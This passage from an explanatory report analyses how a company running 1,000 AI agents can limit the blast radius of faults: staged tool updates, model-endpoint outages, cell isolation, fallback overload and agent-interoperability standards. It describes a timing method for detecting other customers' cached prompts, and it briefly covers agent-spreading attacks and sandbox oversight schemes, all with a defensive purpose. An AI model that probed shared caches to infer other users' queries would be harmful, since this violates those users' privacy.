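If the company updates all 1,000 agents at once, they all have the wrong description for those six hours, an exposure of 6,000 agent-hours. If it starts with one group of 50 and waits a day before updating the next, the exposure is 300 agent-hours, and the other 950 agents continue with the old version.

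The sub-registry could do this by keeping a separate pinned version for each group. On the first day, the operators would change the version for one team, then compare that team's payments with its invoices before changing the next team's version. The registry format lets sub-registries add their own information to each entry, so the company could record which groups may use which version. The July 2026 changes to MCP include neither staged release nor a way to pin a remote tool's description, so the company would have to build both. Cloud operators routinely release software in stages, but staged release of agents' tool descriptions is a proposal.

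The first group has to use the tool normally. A team that makes one payment a month would probably not reveal the error in a day. Similarly, Kinesis's new management program worked well until it reached a cell with an unusual workload.

Six hours may also be too optimistic for a small group. Suppose the accountant notices the error only because wrong payments pile up, and that this takes 6,000 agent-hours of use. With one new group a day, the first three days look like this:

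- On the first day, 50 agents produce 1,200 agent-hours.
- On the second, 100 agents produce 2,400, which makes 3,600 in total.
- On the third, 150 agents produce the remaining 2,400 in 16 hours.

The accountant then notices after 64 hours, when only 150 of the 1,000 agents have the update. But those agents have already made as many wrong payments as all 1,000 would have made in six hours. Staged release therefore works best when operators test the first group's results instead of waiting for complaints.

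### What about urgent security fixes?

Updating agents one group at a time limits the spread of a bad update, but it also delays good ones. With 20 groups updated at a rate of one a day, the last agents receive a security fix 19 days after the first. The company is likely to need such fixes often. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an analysis of more than 19,000 collections of MCP server code, estimates that 3.1% to 8.6% contain flaws that attackers could exploit. If the company's 60 tools were typical, about two to five would have such a flaw.

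The company can use a faster schedule for urgent fixes. For example, it could update 50 agents immediately, another 200 after eight hours and the remaining 750 after 16.

| | All at once | One group of 50 a day | Three waves in 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a bad update noticed after 6 hours | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Noticed after 10 hours | 1,000 | 50 | 250 |
| Noticed after 30 hours | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
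| Noticed after 34 days, like Asana's bug | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average wait for a good update | None | 9.5 days | 13.6 hours |

Whether to release an urgent fix in waves, even on the faster schedule, depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose one urgent fix in 50 is harmful, operators would notice this during the first wave, and a bad update does as much damage to an agent as an attack. Releasing the fix to everyone at once then harms an average of 950 / 50 = 19 more agents than releasing it in waves. But the waves delay the fix by 13.6 hours on average, which exposes the 1,000 agents for a total of about 567 agent-days. If attackers compromise a share a of unprotected agents per day, they compromise about 567 × a agents during the delay. That number reaches 19 when a is about 3.4%. Below that rate the three waves are safer, and above it the company should update everyone immediately.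 Updating one group a day raises the exposure to 9,500 agent-days and lowers the threshold to 0.2%, so the ordinary schedule is a poor choice for a flaw that attackers are already using.

The company can also switch off the flawed tool until the fix has passed its first tests. This stops attacks through the tool without releasing untested software, but the agents can't pay invoices in the meantime. The official registry can help spread the warning. Since February 2026, according to a copy of its code on GitCode, publishers have been able to mark a version as deprecated or deleted and direct users to an alternative. The mark doesn't remove software already installed, so the company's own gateway has to block the calls. If the gateway automatically blocked every marked version, a publisher who marked the wrong one could stop payments for all 1,000 agents. For a tool this important, the company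 might want an employee to confirm the withdrawal first.

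## How could model endpoints be divided?

The company's agents can still do other work if it switches off its payment tool, but all 1,000 stop if the model endpoint fails, because an agent can't choose its next action without the model.

### What lies behind an endpoint

To the company, the endpoint is a single network address, but a request to it passes through several layers. The order varies between providers, but it is roughly this:

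1. A gateway checks the customer's key and its rate limit, which caps how much work the customer may send in a given period.
2. A safety filter, often a smaller model, checks the text for forbidden requests. It may check the answer too.
3. A router picks a server that runs the requested model and has room.
4. The server looks in a cache for earlier work on the same opening text.
5. Accelerators, which are chips built for this kind of arithmetic, produce the answer one token (a short piece of text) at a time. They use the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training.

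Customers normally share all these layers, and a server often works on several customers' requests at once. A fault in the upper layers can cut customers off from healthy servers below. On 21 November 2026, requests to ChatGPT and OpenAI's API failed at rates of up to 75% for about three and a half hours. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's 3.5-Hour Outage Failed 75% of ChatGPT Requests*, attributes the outage to maintenance on a database used by OpenAI's shared authentication service. The maintenance made both of the database's replicas for reading data fail at once.

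A login fault mainly affects people and programs that need to log in again. International Business Times' *Is Claude Down Now?* (2026) reported that during an outage in April 2026, Anthropic's API recovered while logins were still failing, and programmers already logged in to its coding tool could keep working. Digital Trends' *Anthropic's Claude is having a major breakdown today* reported that Anthropic advised users not to sign out during a similar outage. For agents, credentials that expire after an hour limit the damage from theft, but a login outage of three and a half hours would stop every agent within the first hour.

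### Quotas and reserved capacity

A provider's rate limit is a bulkhead between customers, but it doesn't separate teams within the same customer. The company therefore needs to set a limit for each team in its own gateway, as it did for payment requests to the bank.

This limit should reflect how long requests take, because a model may answer one in two seconds and work on another for minutes. Suppose the company is allowed 400 requests in progress at once. Each team normally sends two requests a second that take eight seconds each, so by Little's law it has 16 in progress, and all 20 teams together have 320. Then one team's agents start sending very long contracts, which take 80 seconds each. The team still sends two requests a second, so a limit on requests per second would not stop it. But it would now have 160 in progress, raising the total to 464, which is more than the company is allowed.

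Capping each team at 40 requests in progress would keep the total at 344. The other 19 teams would notice nothing, but the team with the contracts could complete only one request every two seconds.

A large customer may also be able to reserve servers that nobody else uses, if it is willing to pay for them even when its agents are idle. It then no longer competes with other customers for accelerators, but it still depends on the provider's login system and router, and on the model.

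Providers also use limits to ration scarce capacity. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, from SpaceX, the parent of Anthropic's competitor xAI (now SpaceXAI). Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that the data centre has more than 220,000 accelerators, and that Anthropic wanted them mainly to relax its limits on paying users.

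### Regional fleets and shuffle-sharded servers

A provider could turn each region into a cell with its own gateway, router, cache and servers. Two OpenAI outages in December 2024 show that separate locations are not enough to contain a fault. In one, on 11 December, OpenAI installed a new monitoring program across all its servers. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Deployment of Telemetry Service Caused 3-Hour Outage*, the program overloaded the control plane in most of the large clusters, and the outage began four minutes after installation. Services were degraded or unavailable for more than four hours. OpenAI promised to make such changes in phases.

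On 26 December, a data centre belonging to one of OpenAI's cloud providers failed. OpenAI had copies of its databases in other regions, but the cloud provider had to switch to them by hand. Montti points out in *OpenAI Blames Cloud Provider For ChatGPT Outage* that this regional fault had a global effect.

A fault on 22 October 2026 had a smaller reach, affecting users in India, Japan and South Korea, according to International Business Times' *Is ChatGPT Down?*. The article doesn't give the cause, so it's unclear whether a division between regions contained the fault.

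Shuffle sharding could protect customers from a request that crashes model servers. Assigning each customer only a few servers would also let the servers reuse cached work more often. Suppose 100 servers run the same model and each has its own cache. If the router picks among all 100 at random, a follow-up question has a 1% chance of reaching the server that handled the first one. If the router picks at random among five servers assigned to the customer, the chance is 20%.

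Large models make this harder. Anthropic spreads each of its models over tens of chips or more, so even one server is expensive. If a provider divides 100 servers among ten models, each model has only ten, which leaves few combinations. Shuffle sharding is therefore better suited to a provider's most popular models, and its use for model servers is still a proposal.

### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

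In August and early September 2025, three faults made Anthropic's models give worse answers. The models kept running, and their weights had not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces all three faults to the software and settings around the models.

The first fault was in routing. From 5 August, the router sent 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing sent more requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

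The routing was also "sticky", so a user's later requests tended to go to the same server as the first. If a router misdirects 0.8% of requests and chooses a server independently each time, a user who sends 50 requests has a 33% chance of at least one bad answer. If it always keeps each user on the same server, only 0.8% of users are affected, but all 50 of their answers are bad. The real effect was between these two. About 30% of people who used Anthropic's coding tool in this period had at least one misdirected message, and some had many.

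The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that used Google's TPU chips. These servers occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious mistakes into code. The third was a bug in the compiler, which translates software into instructions for those chips. A shortcut for finding the most probable next tokens sometimes returned the wrong ones, but only with certain models and numbers of requests processed together. An older workaround had hidden the bug until Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

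Customers can also use Anthropic's models through Amazon's and Google's clouds, and the second and third faults did not affect them there. Misrouting was also rarer there, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and affecting less than 0.0004% of requests on Google's. The platforms therefore acted as compartments, although Anthropic uses them for capacity and geographic reach. They also made the faults harder to diagnose, because users reported different symptoms at different rates on each platform.

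### Caches shared between customers

Many agents start every request with the same long instructions. A prompt cache stores the model's intermediate calculations for such an opening, so the server can skip them when another request starts the same way. The calculations would be identical anyway, so sharing the cache does not carry one customer's false information into another's answer. But a cached opening gets a faster response, so an attacker can test a guess about what another customer has asked by sending it and measuring the time to the first token.

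*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, then a second account sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending. The researchers compared response times for the second account's prompts with those for entirely new prompts, using 250 measurements of each kind. They found caching at eight providers, and at seven of them one customer's prompt could speed up the response to another customer's. At least five providers made changes after the researchers informed them.

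A service between customers and providers can undo the separation of caches between accounts. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found that all three kept different accounts' caches separate. He then sent requests through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models. OpenRouter used its own credentials, so each provider treated all OpenRouter users as one organisation. As a result, different users shared cached prompts at all three providers, in every test at Groq but in only 4.8% of tests at OpenAI. The sharing stopped when users supplied their own keys for the providers.

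Both studies used random text, so they show that caches can leak but not that anyone has stolen a real prompt this way. The company could easily recreate the problem by giving its gateway a single key for all 20 teams. An agent in one team might then be able to check whether the personnel department had recently asked about a certain employee. Separate keys may not be enough, because some providers share a cache across an organisation. With those providers, the company would need separate accounts.

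Separate caches cost more. OpenAI charges 90% less for cached input on its GPT-5 models. Suppose each of the 20 teams sends ten requests with the same opening, all while that opening is still cached. With one shared cache, the company pays the full price for the opening once and a tenth of it 199 times, or 20.9 times the full price. With 20 caches, it pays 38 times the full price for the same opening.

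### How fallback can spread an overload

The monitoring service IsDown counted 45 OpenAI incidents in the 90 days to late October 2026, according to International Business Times. Only one was major, and the median incident lasted just under two hours. A company that can't tolerate such interruptions can have its agents switch to another endpoint, but that endpoint may share faults with the first.

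| Fallback | Helps against | May still fail because of |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, another region | A failed data centre | Common logins, settings sent to all regions, the model's own defects |
| Another model, same provider | A fault on one model's servers | Common logins, routers and data centres |
| Same model, another company's cloud | Faults in the first provider's login or router | The model's own defects |
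| Another provider's model | Most faults at the first provider | Rented data centres, a surge of fallback traffic, similar errors |

Several models from one provider often fail together. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) records nearly three hours of errors on 24 August in the company's newest models and the older Opus 4.8. A second Anthropic notice, also titled *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), reports that three models failed at the same time on 22 September. Two of them recovered at least half an hour before the third, so switching models would have helped for part of the outage.

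Another provider's model is more independent, but switching to it can overload that provider. Suppose providers A, B and C can each handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receive 800. A fails, and half of its traffic switches to B, which now receives 1,200. If B rejects the extra 200 and those callers switch to C, C receives 1,000, which is its limit. But if B collapses under the load and half of its 1,200 requests move to C, C receives 1,400 and may collapse too, so a fault at one company can stop all three even though they share no hardware.

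A large provider could easily absorb one company's 1,000 agents, but many companies with the same plan could overload it if they all switched within the same few minutes. Providers can protect themselves by capping each customer's traffic and rejecting the excess early. The company can reserve a small allowance with the second provider and use it only for urgent work. For example, if it normally has 320 requests in progress, it might reserve capacity for 60, use that for payments and customer support, and let research tasks wait.

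The company also has to distinguish an outage from a refusal. If its gateway treats refusals as outages, then when one provider's safety filter blocks a request, the gateway will try other providers until one accepts it.

On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages, which *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called unusual. Anthropic reported its first errors at 6:23 a.m. Pacific time, Grok failed at about 6:30, and OpenAI's trouble started more than an hour later. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* quotes an analyst who advised companies to plan for fallback and use several models. It also reports users' speculation that people who had lost access to Claude and Grok overloaded ChatGPT by switching to it.

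This outage is weak evidence that fallback spreads overload. The timing fits, but OpenAI blamed a routing error, and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) notes that public information has not confirmed a common cause.

The other two may have been physically linked. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, attributed its outage to its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceXAI but has not said whether the Memphis problem caused its own errors, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). If it did, a company using Claude with Grok as its fallback would have depended on the same site for both.

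Having several suppliers doesn't help if a product needs all of them. Cursor, a coding tool that uses models from several providers, blamed its disruption that morning on the faults at Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

### Why separate hardware leaves the same errors

Even if a provider gave each of the company's 20 teams its own login system, router, cache and accelerators, all 20 cells would run the same weights. If the model tends to read 03/04 as 4 March when a supplier means 3 April, agents in every cell will make this mistake. Such a defect counts towards β in the common-cause calculation, so adding cells doesn't reduce it.

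Running different models in different cells has the same effect on risk as dividing a service. Suppose each model has a 10% chance of a serious hidden defect. If all 1,000 agents use one model, there is a 10% chance that all of them are affected. If the company divides them equally among four models with independent defects, the chance that at least one group of 250 is affected rises to 34%, but the chance that all four groups are affected falls to 1 in 10,000. The average number of affected agents is 100 either way.

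Models' errors are not independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

The researchers used two public leaderboards. From Helm, run by Stanford, they took 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. From a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, they took 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions. Most of these questions had ten possible answers, so random agreement would have been 13%, but models that were both wrong agreed 42%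 of the time.

Models from the same company or with the same basic design made errors that were more alike. But accurate models also tended to make the same errors, even when they came from different companies. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

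These results matter if the company uses a second model to check the first and has a person look at every disagreement. The check misses an error only if the second model makes the same one. The share of errors it misses is

P(second model wrong, given that the first is) × P(same wrong answer, given that both are wrong)

If each model were independently wrong 10% of the time and picked one of three wrong answers at random, the check would miss 3.3% of the first model's errors (10% × 33%). But a confusing contract is likely to mislead both models. If the second model were wrong in 40% of the cases where the first is, and the two gave the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, as on Helm, the check would miss 24% of the first model's errors. A copy of the first model would probably miss far more.

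Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real résumés, in which each employer interviewed the best-ranked quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer instead used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of the agreement between models may be justified, since a badly qualified applicant should rank low everywhere, so the simulation doesn't show how many of the models' decisions are wrong.

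The study covers models available by mid-2025 and mostly exam-style questions. Newer models are more accurate, so they may share even more of their remaining errors if the pattern still holds. But models can differ widely in how susceptible they are to attacks. In the AgentWorm tests, the attack succeeded about twice as often on the most compliant model as on the most resistant one. Using several models could therefore slow an attack even where it does little to reduce reasoning errors.

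### Releasing a new model version

A new model version can introduce defects. If the provider offers both the old and new versions for a while, the company can move one team of 50 agents to the new version first, as it would with a tool update. This works well for faults that appear quickly, such as being unable to call the payment tool, but less well for rare mistakes with delayed consequences.

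Suppose the new version pays one invoice in 5,000 twice, and each team handles 1,000 invoices a day. A one-day trial with one team has an 82% chance of producing no double payments. The chance of at least one reaches 95% after about 15,000 invoices, which takes the team 15 days. If suppliers take three weeks to report a double payment, the trial has to last 36 days.

If the company instead adds one team a day, the agents with the new version will have handled 15,000 invoices after five days. But the first complaint may still not arrive until day 26, and by then all 1,000 agents will have had the new version for almost a week. One complaint may not reveal the cause, since the old version presumably made mistakes too.

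Three faults at Anthropic in 2025 show how hard it is to notice a small decline in quality. The company's engineers normally run benchmarks and send changes to a small group first, but these checks did not reveal the faults, partly because, according to Anthropic, its models often recover well from isolated mistakes. Users began to complain in early August, but their complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback, and the company did not open an investigation until late August. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

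The company could find rare errors faster by running both versions on the same invoices and carrying out only the old version's decisions. With invoices from all 20 teams, the comparison would cover 15,000 in less than a day, and staff could examine every difference without waiting for a supplier to complain. The company would pay for two models during the test. The comparison would also miss errors that both versions make, and problems that develop only when agents act on the new version's decisions over several days.

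Other parts of the system behind an endpoint can change even when a customer pins the model version. In Anthropic's case, answer quality changed although customers were requesting the same models as before. A company that uses a model endpoint should therefore run a fixed set of test tasks every day, separately for each region or cloud it uses, even when it hasn't changed versions.

Returning to the old version doesn't undo what the new one has written. If agents saved false payment terms under the new version, those records will still mislead them after the return. Each entry in the memory store should be labelled with the model version that wrote it, so operators can find the suspect entries and check them against the original documents.

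## What does isolation cost when agents are meant to work together?

The divisions described so far leave the company with more copies of its databases, payment tools, caches and accounts with model providers. The copies cost money, and the boundaries between them make it harder for agents to get the help they need from each other.

### How much spare capacity do cells need?

The following numbers are invented, but the calculation applies to any shared pool. Suppose a provider serves 10,000 agents. On average, each agent is idle for 25 minutes out of 26 and uses 26 units of computing capacity in the remaining minute. Each agent's demand then has a mean of 1 unit and a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the mean) of 5 units. If the agents work independently, idle ones partly offset busy ones, so total demand has a mean of 10,000 units and a standard deviation of only 5 × √10,000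 = 500. A provider that keeps a reserve of three standard deviations needs 1,500 spare units, or 15% of mean demand.

If the provider divides the agents into 25 equal cells, each cell serves 400 of them. A cell's demand has a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 5 × √400 = 100, so the same rule requires 300 spare units, or 75% of the mean. The 25 cells together need 7,500 spare units instead of 1,500, which raises total capacity by 52%, from 11,500 to 17,500. In general, dividing a pool into c equal cells multiplies the total number of spare units by √c.

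Real agents are rarely independent. Many start work at nine on Monday, or retry at the same moment after an outage. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents' demand and a pool serves m agents, the reserve as a share of mean demand is

3 × 5 × √((1 + (m − 1) × ρ) / m)

| Correlation between any two agents | Reserve, one pool | Reserve, 25 cells | Extra total capacity for cells |
|---|---|---|---|
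| 0 | 15% | 75% | 52% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 89% | 26% |
| 0.01 | 151% | 168% | 7% |

A correlation of 0.01 between two agents' demand is too small to notice by watching them, but 10,000 agents form about 50 million pairs. Their peaks then coincide often enough that even a large pool can't smooth them out. The provider needs far more capacity whether or not it divides the pool, and dividing it adds little to the cost.

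The opposite happens if demand rises and falls together within each cell but not between cells, for example because each cell serves one department with its own deadlines. With a correlation of 0.01 within cells and none between them, the 25 cells need twice the total capacity of a single pool. Operators could mix departments with different busy hours in each cell, but this may put agents that work together in different cells.

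A floating reserve of servers that can join any cell can recover part of the loss. If demand is independent across cells, the provider could give each cell a reserve of only one standard deviation, or 25% of mean demand, and keep about 600 units in the floating reserve. The total reserve would then be about 31% of mean demand instead of 75%. This works better for model servers, which can start each assignment with an empty cache, than for databases. The provider would also have to limit how much of the floating reserve one cell can take, or a runaway cell could use it all.

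### What else do cells cost?

AWS lists four disadvantages of cells: a more complex architecture, more expensive infrastructure, specialised tools and practices for running many copies, and the need to invest in a routing layer. It says operators can often limit the infrastructure expense by regrouping machines they already have, as in the example of the 30 servers. Discounts for committing to a certain amount of use also reduce the expense.

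Regrouping machines into cells works if they had plenty of spare capacity before. In the example above, dividing the single pool's 11,500 units among 25 cells would give each cell 460, and a cell would run short more than a quarter of the time. AWS's comparison of cell sizes is inconsistent here. It lists fewer idle resources as an advantage of small cells and better use of capacity as an advantage of large ones. The arithmetic supports the second claim when demand is independent.

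Some overhead also depends on the number of cells and hardly on their size. A database that keeps three copies of its data needs three servers in each of the company's 20 memory cells, or 60 servers, even if three could handle the whole load. Every release has to go to all 20 cells, which is why AWS regards automated releases as essential from the beginning. Engineers who investigate a failed request first have to find out which cell handled it.

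### When one task needs several cells

Suppose the company puts its 20 teams into ten cells, two teams in each, and one cell fails. A task that stays within a single cell has a 10% chance of needing the broken one. But taking on a new supplier may require agents from purchasing, legal, finance, planning and the warehouse. If these five teams are in five different cells, the task has a 50% chance of failing, even though the fault has stayed in one cell.

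If 80% of tasks need one cell and 20% need five, the failure stops 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18% of all tasks. The company's dashboard might still show that 90% of its agents are healthy.

Dividing a service into cells can increase downtime for tasks that span several cells. The undivided invoicing service in the earlier example failed for six hours a year, and customers lost the same six hours if every cell failed as often and for as long as the old service had. A task that needs k cells loses up to k times as much, because it stops whenever any of them is down. With five cells, that is up to 30 hours a year, compared with six in an undivided system, where all five teams would have failed together. Cells still prevent most total outages, but a company whose agents constantly hand work to each other may lose more time overall unless its cells become much more reliable.

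Instead of giving each department a cell, the company could assign suppliers to cells by region and put a few purchasing, legal, finance, planning and warehouse agents in each. Taking on a supplier would then need only one cell, and the failure of one cell would stop 10% of these tasks instead of half. But the 50 legal agents would be split into ten groups of five. If contracts piled up in one region, idle legal agents elsewhere could not help, and a lesson learned in one group would reach the others only through the slow common layer of memory.

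Another remedy is to give each agent a stand-in in a different cell. Suppose a system has ten cells and a task has five roles, each with a main agent in one cell and a stand-in in another, so that every cell holds one of the task's ten agents. The task can then survive the failure of any single cell. If two random cells fail, the task stops only if they hold the two agents for the same role, which happens in 5 of 45 possible combinations, or 11%. Without stand-ins, the task would need five particular cells, and two random failures would stop it 78% of the time.

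A stand-in has to be able to interpret the same requests and access the necessary data. That is much easier if agents and tools from different suppliers follow common standards.

### The case for common standards

Before MCP, developers had to build a separate connection for every combination of model and platform, according to The Sociable's *With 190 organizations now in the Agentic AI Foundation, Solvd joins*. If the company used four models and 60 tools, it would need 240 connections. With a common standard, each model and each tool needs to support it only once, for a total of 64 implementations. A small toolmaker can then reach every customer without negotiating with each model provider, which encourages competition.

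MCP connects agents to tools, while Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced in April 2025, connects agents to each other. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) describes the aim as a "common language" for agents built with different software. According to AI Central's *Protocols in Production*, each agent publishes an "agent card", a file that lists what the agent can do, what input it accepts and where to reach it. Another agent reads the card and creates a task, and the agent that published the card reports its progress until the task is done.

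In AI Central's example, a customer-support agent uses MCP to look up a customer's account, then uses A2A to pass the case to a billing agent authorized to issue refunds. The support agent sends only what the billing agent needs for the task, and each agent's memory and tool settings remain private. The agents therefore share less through A2A than they would through a common memory store, although the text of a task can still pass a false payment term from one agent to another.

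When the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, took over A2A, it argued that the protocol would let companies combine agents from several sources and depend less on any one vendor. This also improves resilience, because if the company can replace its billing agent with another vendor's, an outage at the first vendor need not stop its refunds. Sharing also saves work, as Rezazadeh and colleagues showed in their test of shared memory.

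Both standards now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation launched in December 2025 with projects from Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block. Anthropic contributed MCP. A2A had been a separate Linux Foundation project since June 2025, and A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) announced the move on 27 August. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported 146 member organisations in February 2026, and a later announcement reported 305 by 22 October. Its top-tier members include AWS, Microsoft and Google, as InfoQ (2025) reported, and an AWS director chairs its governing board.

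A2A has also absorbed a rival, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol. A2A's first stable version appeared in March 2026 and added signed agent cards, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. A signature lets a company check who issued a card, but not whether the agent is reliable. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports more than 150 supporting organisations and production use in several industries. These figures come from the project itself and cover supporters, not the tasks that agents exchange.

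### Permeable sandboxes

Some researchers propose letting agents trade across boundaries, with controls. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets in which agents deal with each other. They consider a fully sealed sandbox useless because agents eventually have to deal with people and ordinary businesses.

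One of their ideas is a separate currency for agents. Suppose the company's agents pay each other for computing time in credits, and a gateway converts at most €10,000 worth of credits into real money per day. If two agents get stuck in a bidding war overnight and run up a bill of a million credits, the company can lose no more than €10,000 before somebody looks at the accounts. The limit acts as a bulkhead for money, but it doesn't stop a false payment term from crossing the boundary, because no credits have to be converted for that to happen.

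The evidence comes mainly from financial markets. Tomašev and colleagues point to the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden collapse. The crash shows how quickly programs can destabilise a market, but it doesn't show that a separate currency would contain the damage. It is also unclear who would introduce one. Permeability results from many people's choices, so changing it requires them to act together.

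In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) develop the idea for a more distant risk, that many limited agents might together acquire the general abilities that none has alone. Their sandbox defines, monitors and controls every channel in and out. Agents get outside data through approved gateways, and people check consequential actions before they take effect. Inside, firewalls separate smaller markets. For example, an agent that runs code could call one with access to data only through a slow, monitored gateway.

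Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge what they call the leakage problem: the sandbox is valuable only if agents can affect the world, but every channel that allows this can also let harm out. They also warn that agents could overwhelm the people who check them. If each of the company's 1,000 agents took 20 outside actions a day and each check lasted a minute, the checks would occupy about 42 people working eight-hour days. If a program passed only the riskiest 2% to a person, one employee could check them all, but the company would depend on the program to recognise which actions were risky.

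They would also charge agents for harming others. An agent that fills a common database with near-copies of existing entries makes searching slower and less accurate for everyone, so it would pay a higher fee than one that adds something new. The researchers note that repetition is sometimes useful. Like MemClaw's duplicate filter, the fee could discourage corrections that look almost identical to the false entry.

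Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of these measures are not yet fully developed. They want several independent bodies to oversee the markets, but some parts, such as a directory of agents' identities, would need central administration. Whoever took control of those parts could switch off the safeguards or use them against competitors.

### A separate channel for agents

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes that online services give agents their own channel, separate from the one people use, such as a special interface or a reserved block of internet addresses. One company could do this alone. If a malicious message started spreading from agent to agent, the service could close the agent channel while people continued to use the website.

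Separate channels for agents have good precedents. Payment companies isolate the systems that hold card data, some hospitals keep different kinds of medical data on separate networks, and Wi-Fi routers offer guest networks. Operators can separate traffic, but agents may not stay in their channel if they can use websites like a person. Chan and colleagues suggest encouraging agents to use their channel by making it faster and its limits more generous. They wrote in January 2025 that agents had difficulty with websites designed for people, and warned that the opportunity to steer them into separate channels might not last. Agents have become much more capable since, so they probably have less incentive to use a separate channel.

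The benefit of closing the channel depends on how many agents use it. Suppose 80% of the traffic between agents goes through it. If the fault spreads equally through all traffic, closing the channel during an outbreak cuts the spread between agents to a fifth of its former rate, which gives operators five times as long to respond. Closing it achieves much less if most of the infected agents avoid the channel.

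Chan and colleagues also distinguish tools that need wide adoption from tools that help their first user. Identifiers for agents are useful only if others recognise them, but a system that lets a manager stop or undo an agent's action is useful even if no other company has one. The second kind is the safer investment for a company that wants to limit its blast radius now.

### Who bears the risk of a connection?

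A cloud provider can divide its own service into cells because it owns all the machines, and it has a reason to do so because it loses customers and reputation if they fail together. The company with 1,000 agents has similar authority over its own teams, but nobody has that authority over agents from thousands of companies.

Suppose a firm would gain €100,000 a year by connecting its agents to those of 50 other firms. The connection would add €20,000 a year to its own expected losses from faults and €3,000 to those of each other firm. The firm connects because it comes out €80,000 ahead, but the others together lose €150,000, so the group is €70,000 worse off. If all 51 firms do the same, each ends up €70,000 a year worse off, because it loses €150,000 from the others' connections and gains only €80,000 from its own.

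A charge of €150,000 would make the firm take the others' losses into account. But someone has to estimate those losses in advance, which Tomašev and colleagues consider difficult. If a regulator estimated them at €1,000 per firm instead of €3,000, the charge would be €50,000 and the firm would still connect.

Competition can make the problem worse. Safety checks cost money and slow an agent down, so a careful vendor may lose customers to a careless one. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that would let careful vendors charge more. However, Chan and colleagues describe an analysis that found websites with a certain company's privacy certificate were less trustworthy than those without it.

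### What banks can teach about connections

Banks face a similar incentive problem. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2013) concluded that banks consider how their failure would affect their immediate creditors, but not the rest of the network. The published version, *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015), examines whether more connections make a banking system safer.

In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, banks borrow from each other and invest the money. A bank whose investment does badly may have to sell it early at a loss. If the proceeds don't cover its debts, it defaults, and its creditors may then default too. In the model, dense connections protect the system against small shocks, because many banks share the loss. Beyond a certain size of shock, the same connections spread the damage, and a system of weakly connected groups does better.

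A simplified example shows why. Ten banks can each absorb €10 million in losses. One of them fails, and its creditors take a loss. Any creditor that loses more than €10 million also fails and passes the rest of its loss on to its own creditors. The table shows how many of the other nine banks fail.

| Loss to creditors | Every bank lends to all others | Each bank borrows from one other, in a ring | Two separate groups of five |
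|---|---|---|---|
| €45 million | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| €180 million | 9 | 9 | 4 |

When every bank lends to all the others, the smaller shock costs nine creditors €5 million each, and they survive. The larger shock costs them €20 million each, and they all fail. When the banks are split into two separate groups, the four creditors in the affected group fail even under the smaller shock, but the other five banks are safe from either shock.

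Overload among model providers works much like this. In the earlier example, half of provider A's traffic moved to B and overloaded it. If that traffic had been split evenly between B and C, each would have had just enough capacity to handle its share. More connections therefore help with a small failure, but a large enough failure overloads every connected provider.

The analogy fails for false information. When nine banks share a loss of €45 million, each loses €5 million, but nine agents that receive a false payment term each get the whole error. Extra connections do not dilute even a small error, and they help only if they also bring corrections, such as a copy of the signed contract.

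The model also assumes fixed debts between banks with equal total claims and liabilities. But agents can form new connections within seconds, and some parts of their networks, such as a popular registry, have far more connections than others. Acemoglu and colleagues stress that the effect of a network depends on how its members interact. In their related work on supply links between industries, where effects are proportional and nobody defaults, the risk of a large downturn depended on how unequal the connections were, not on how dense they were.

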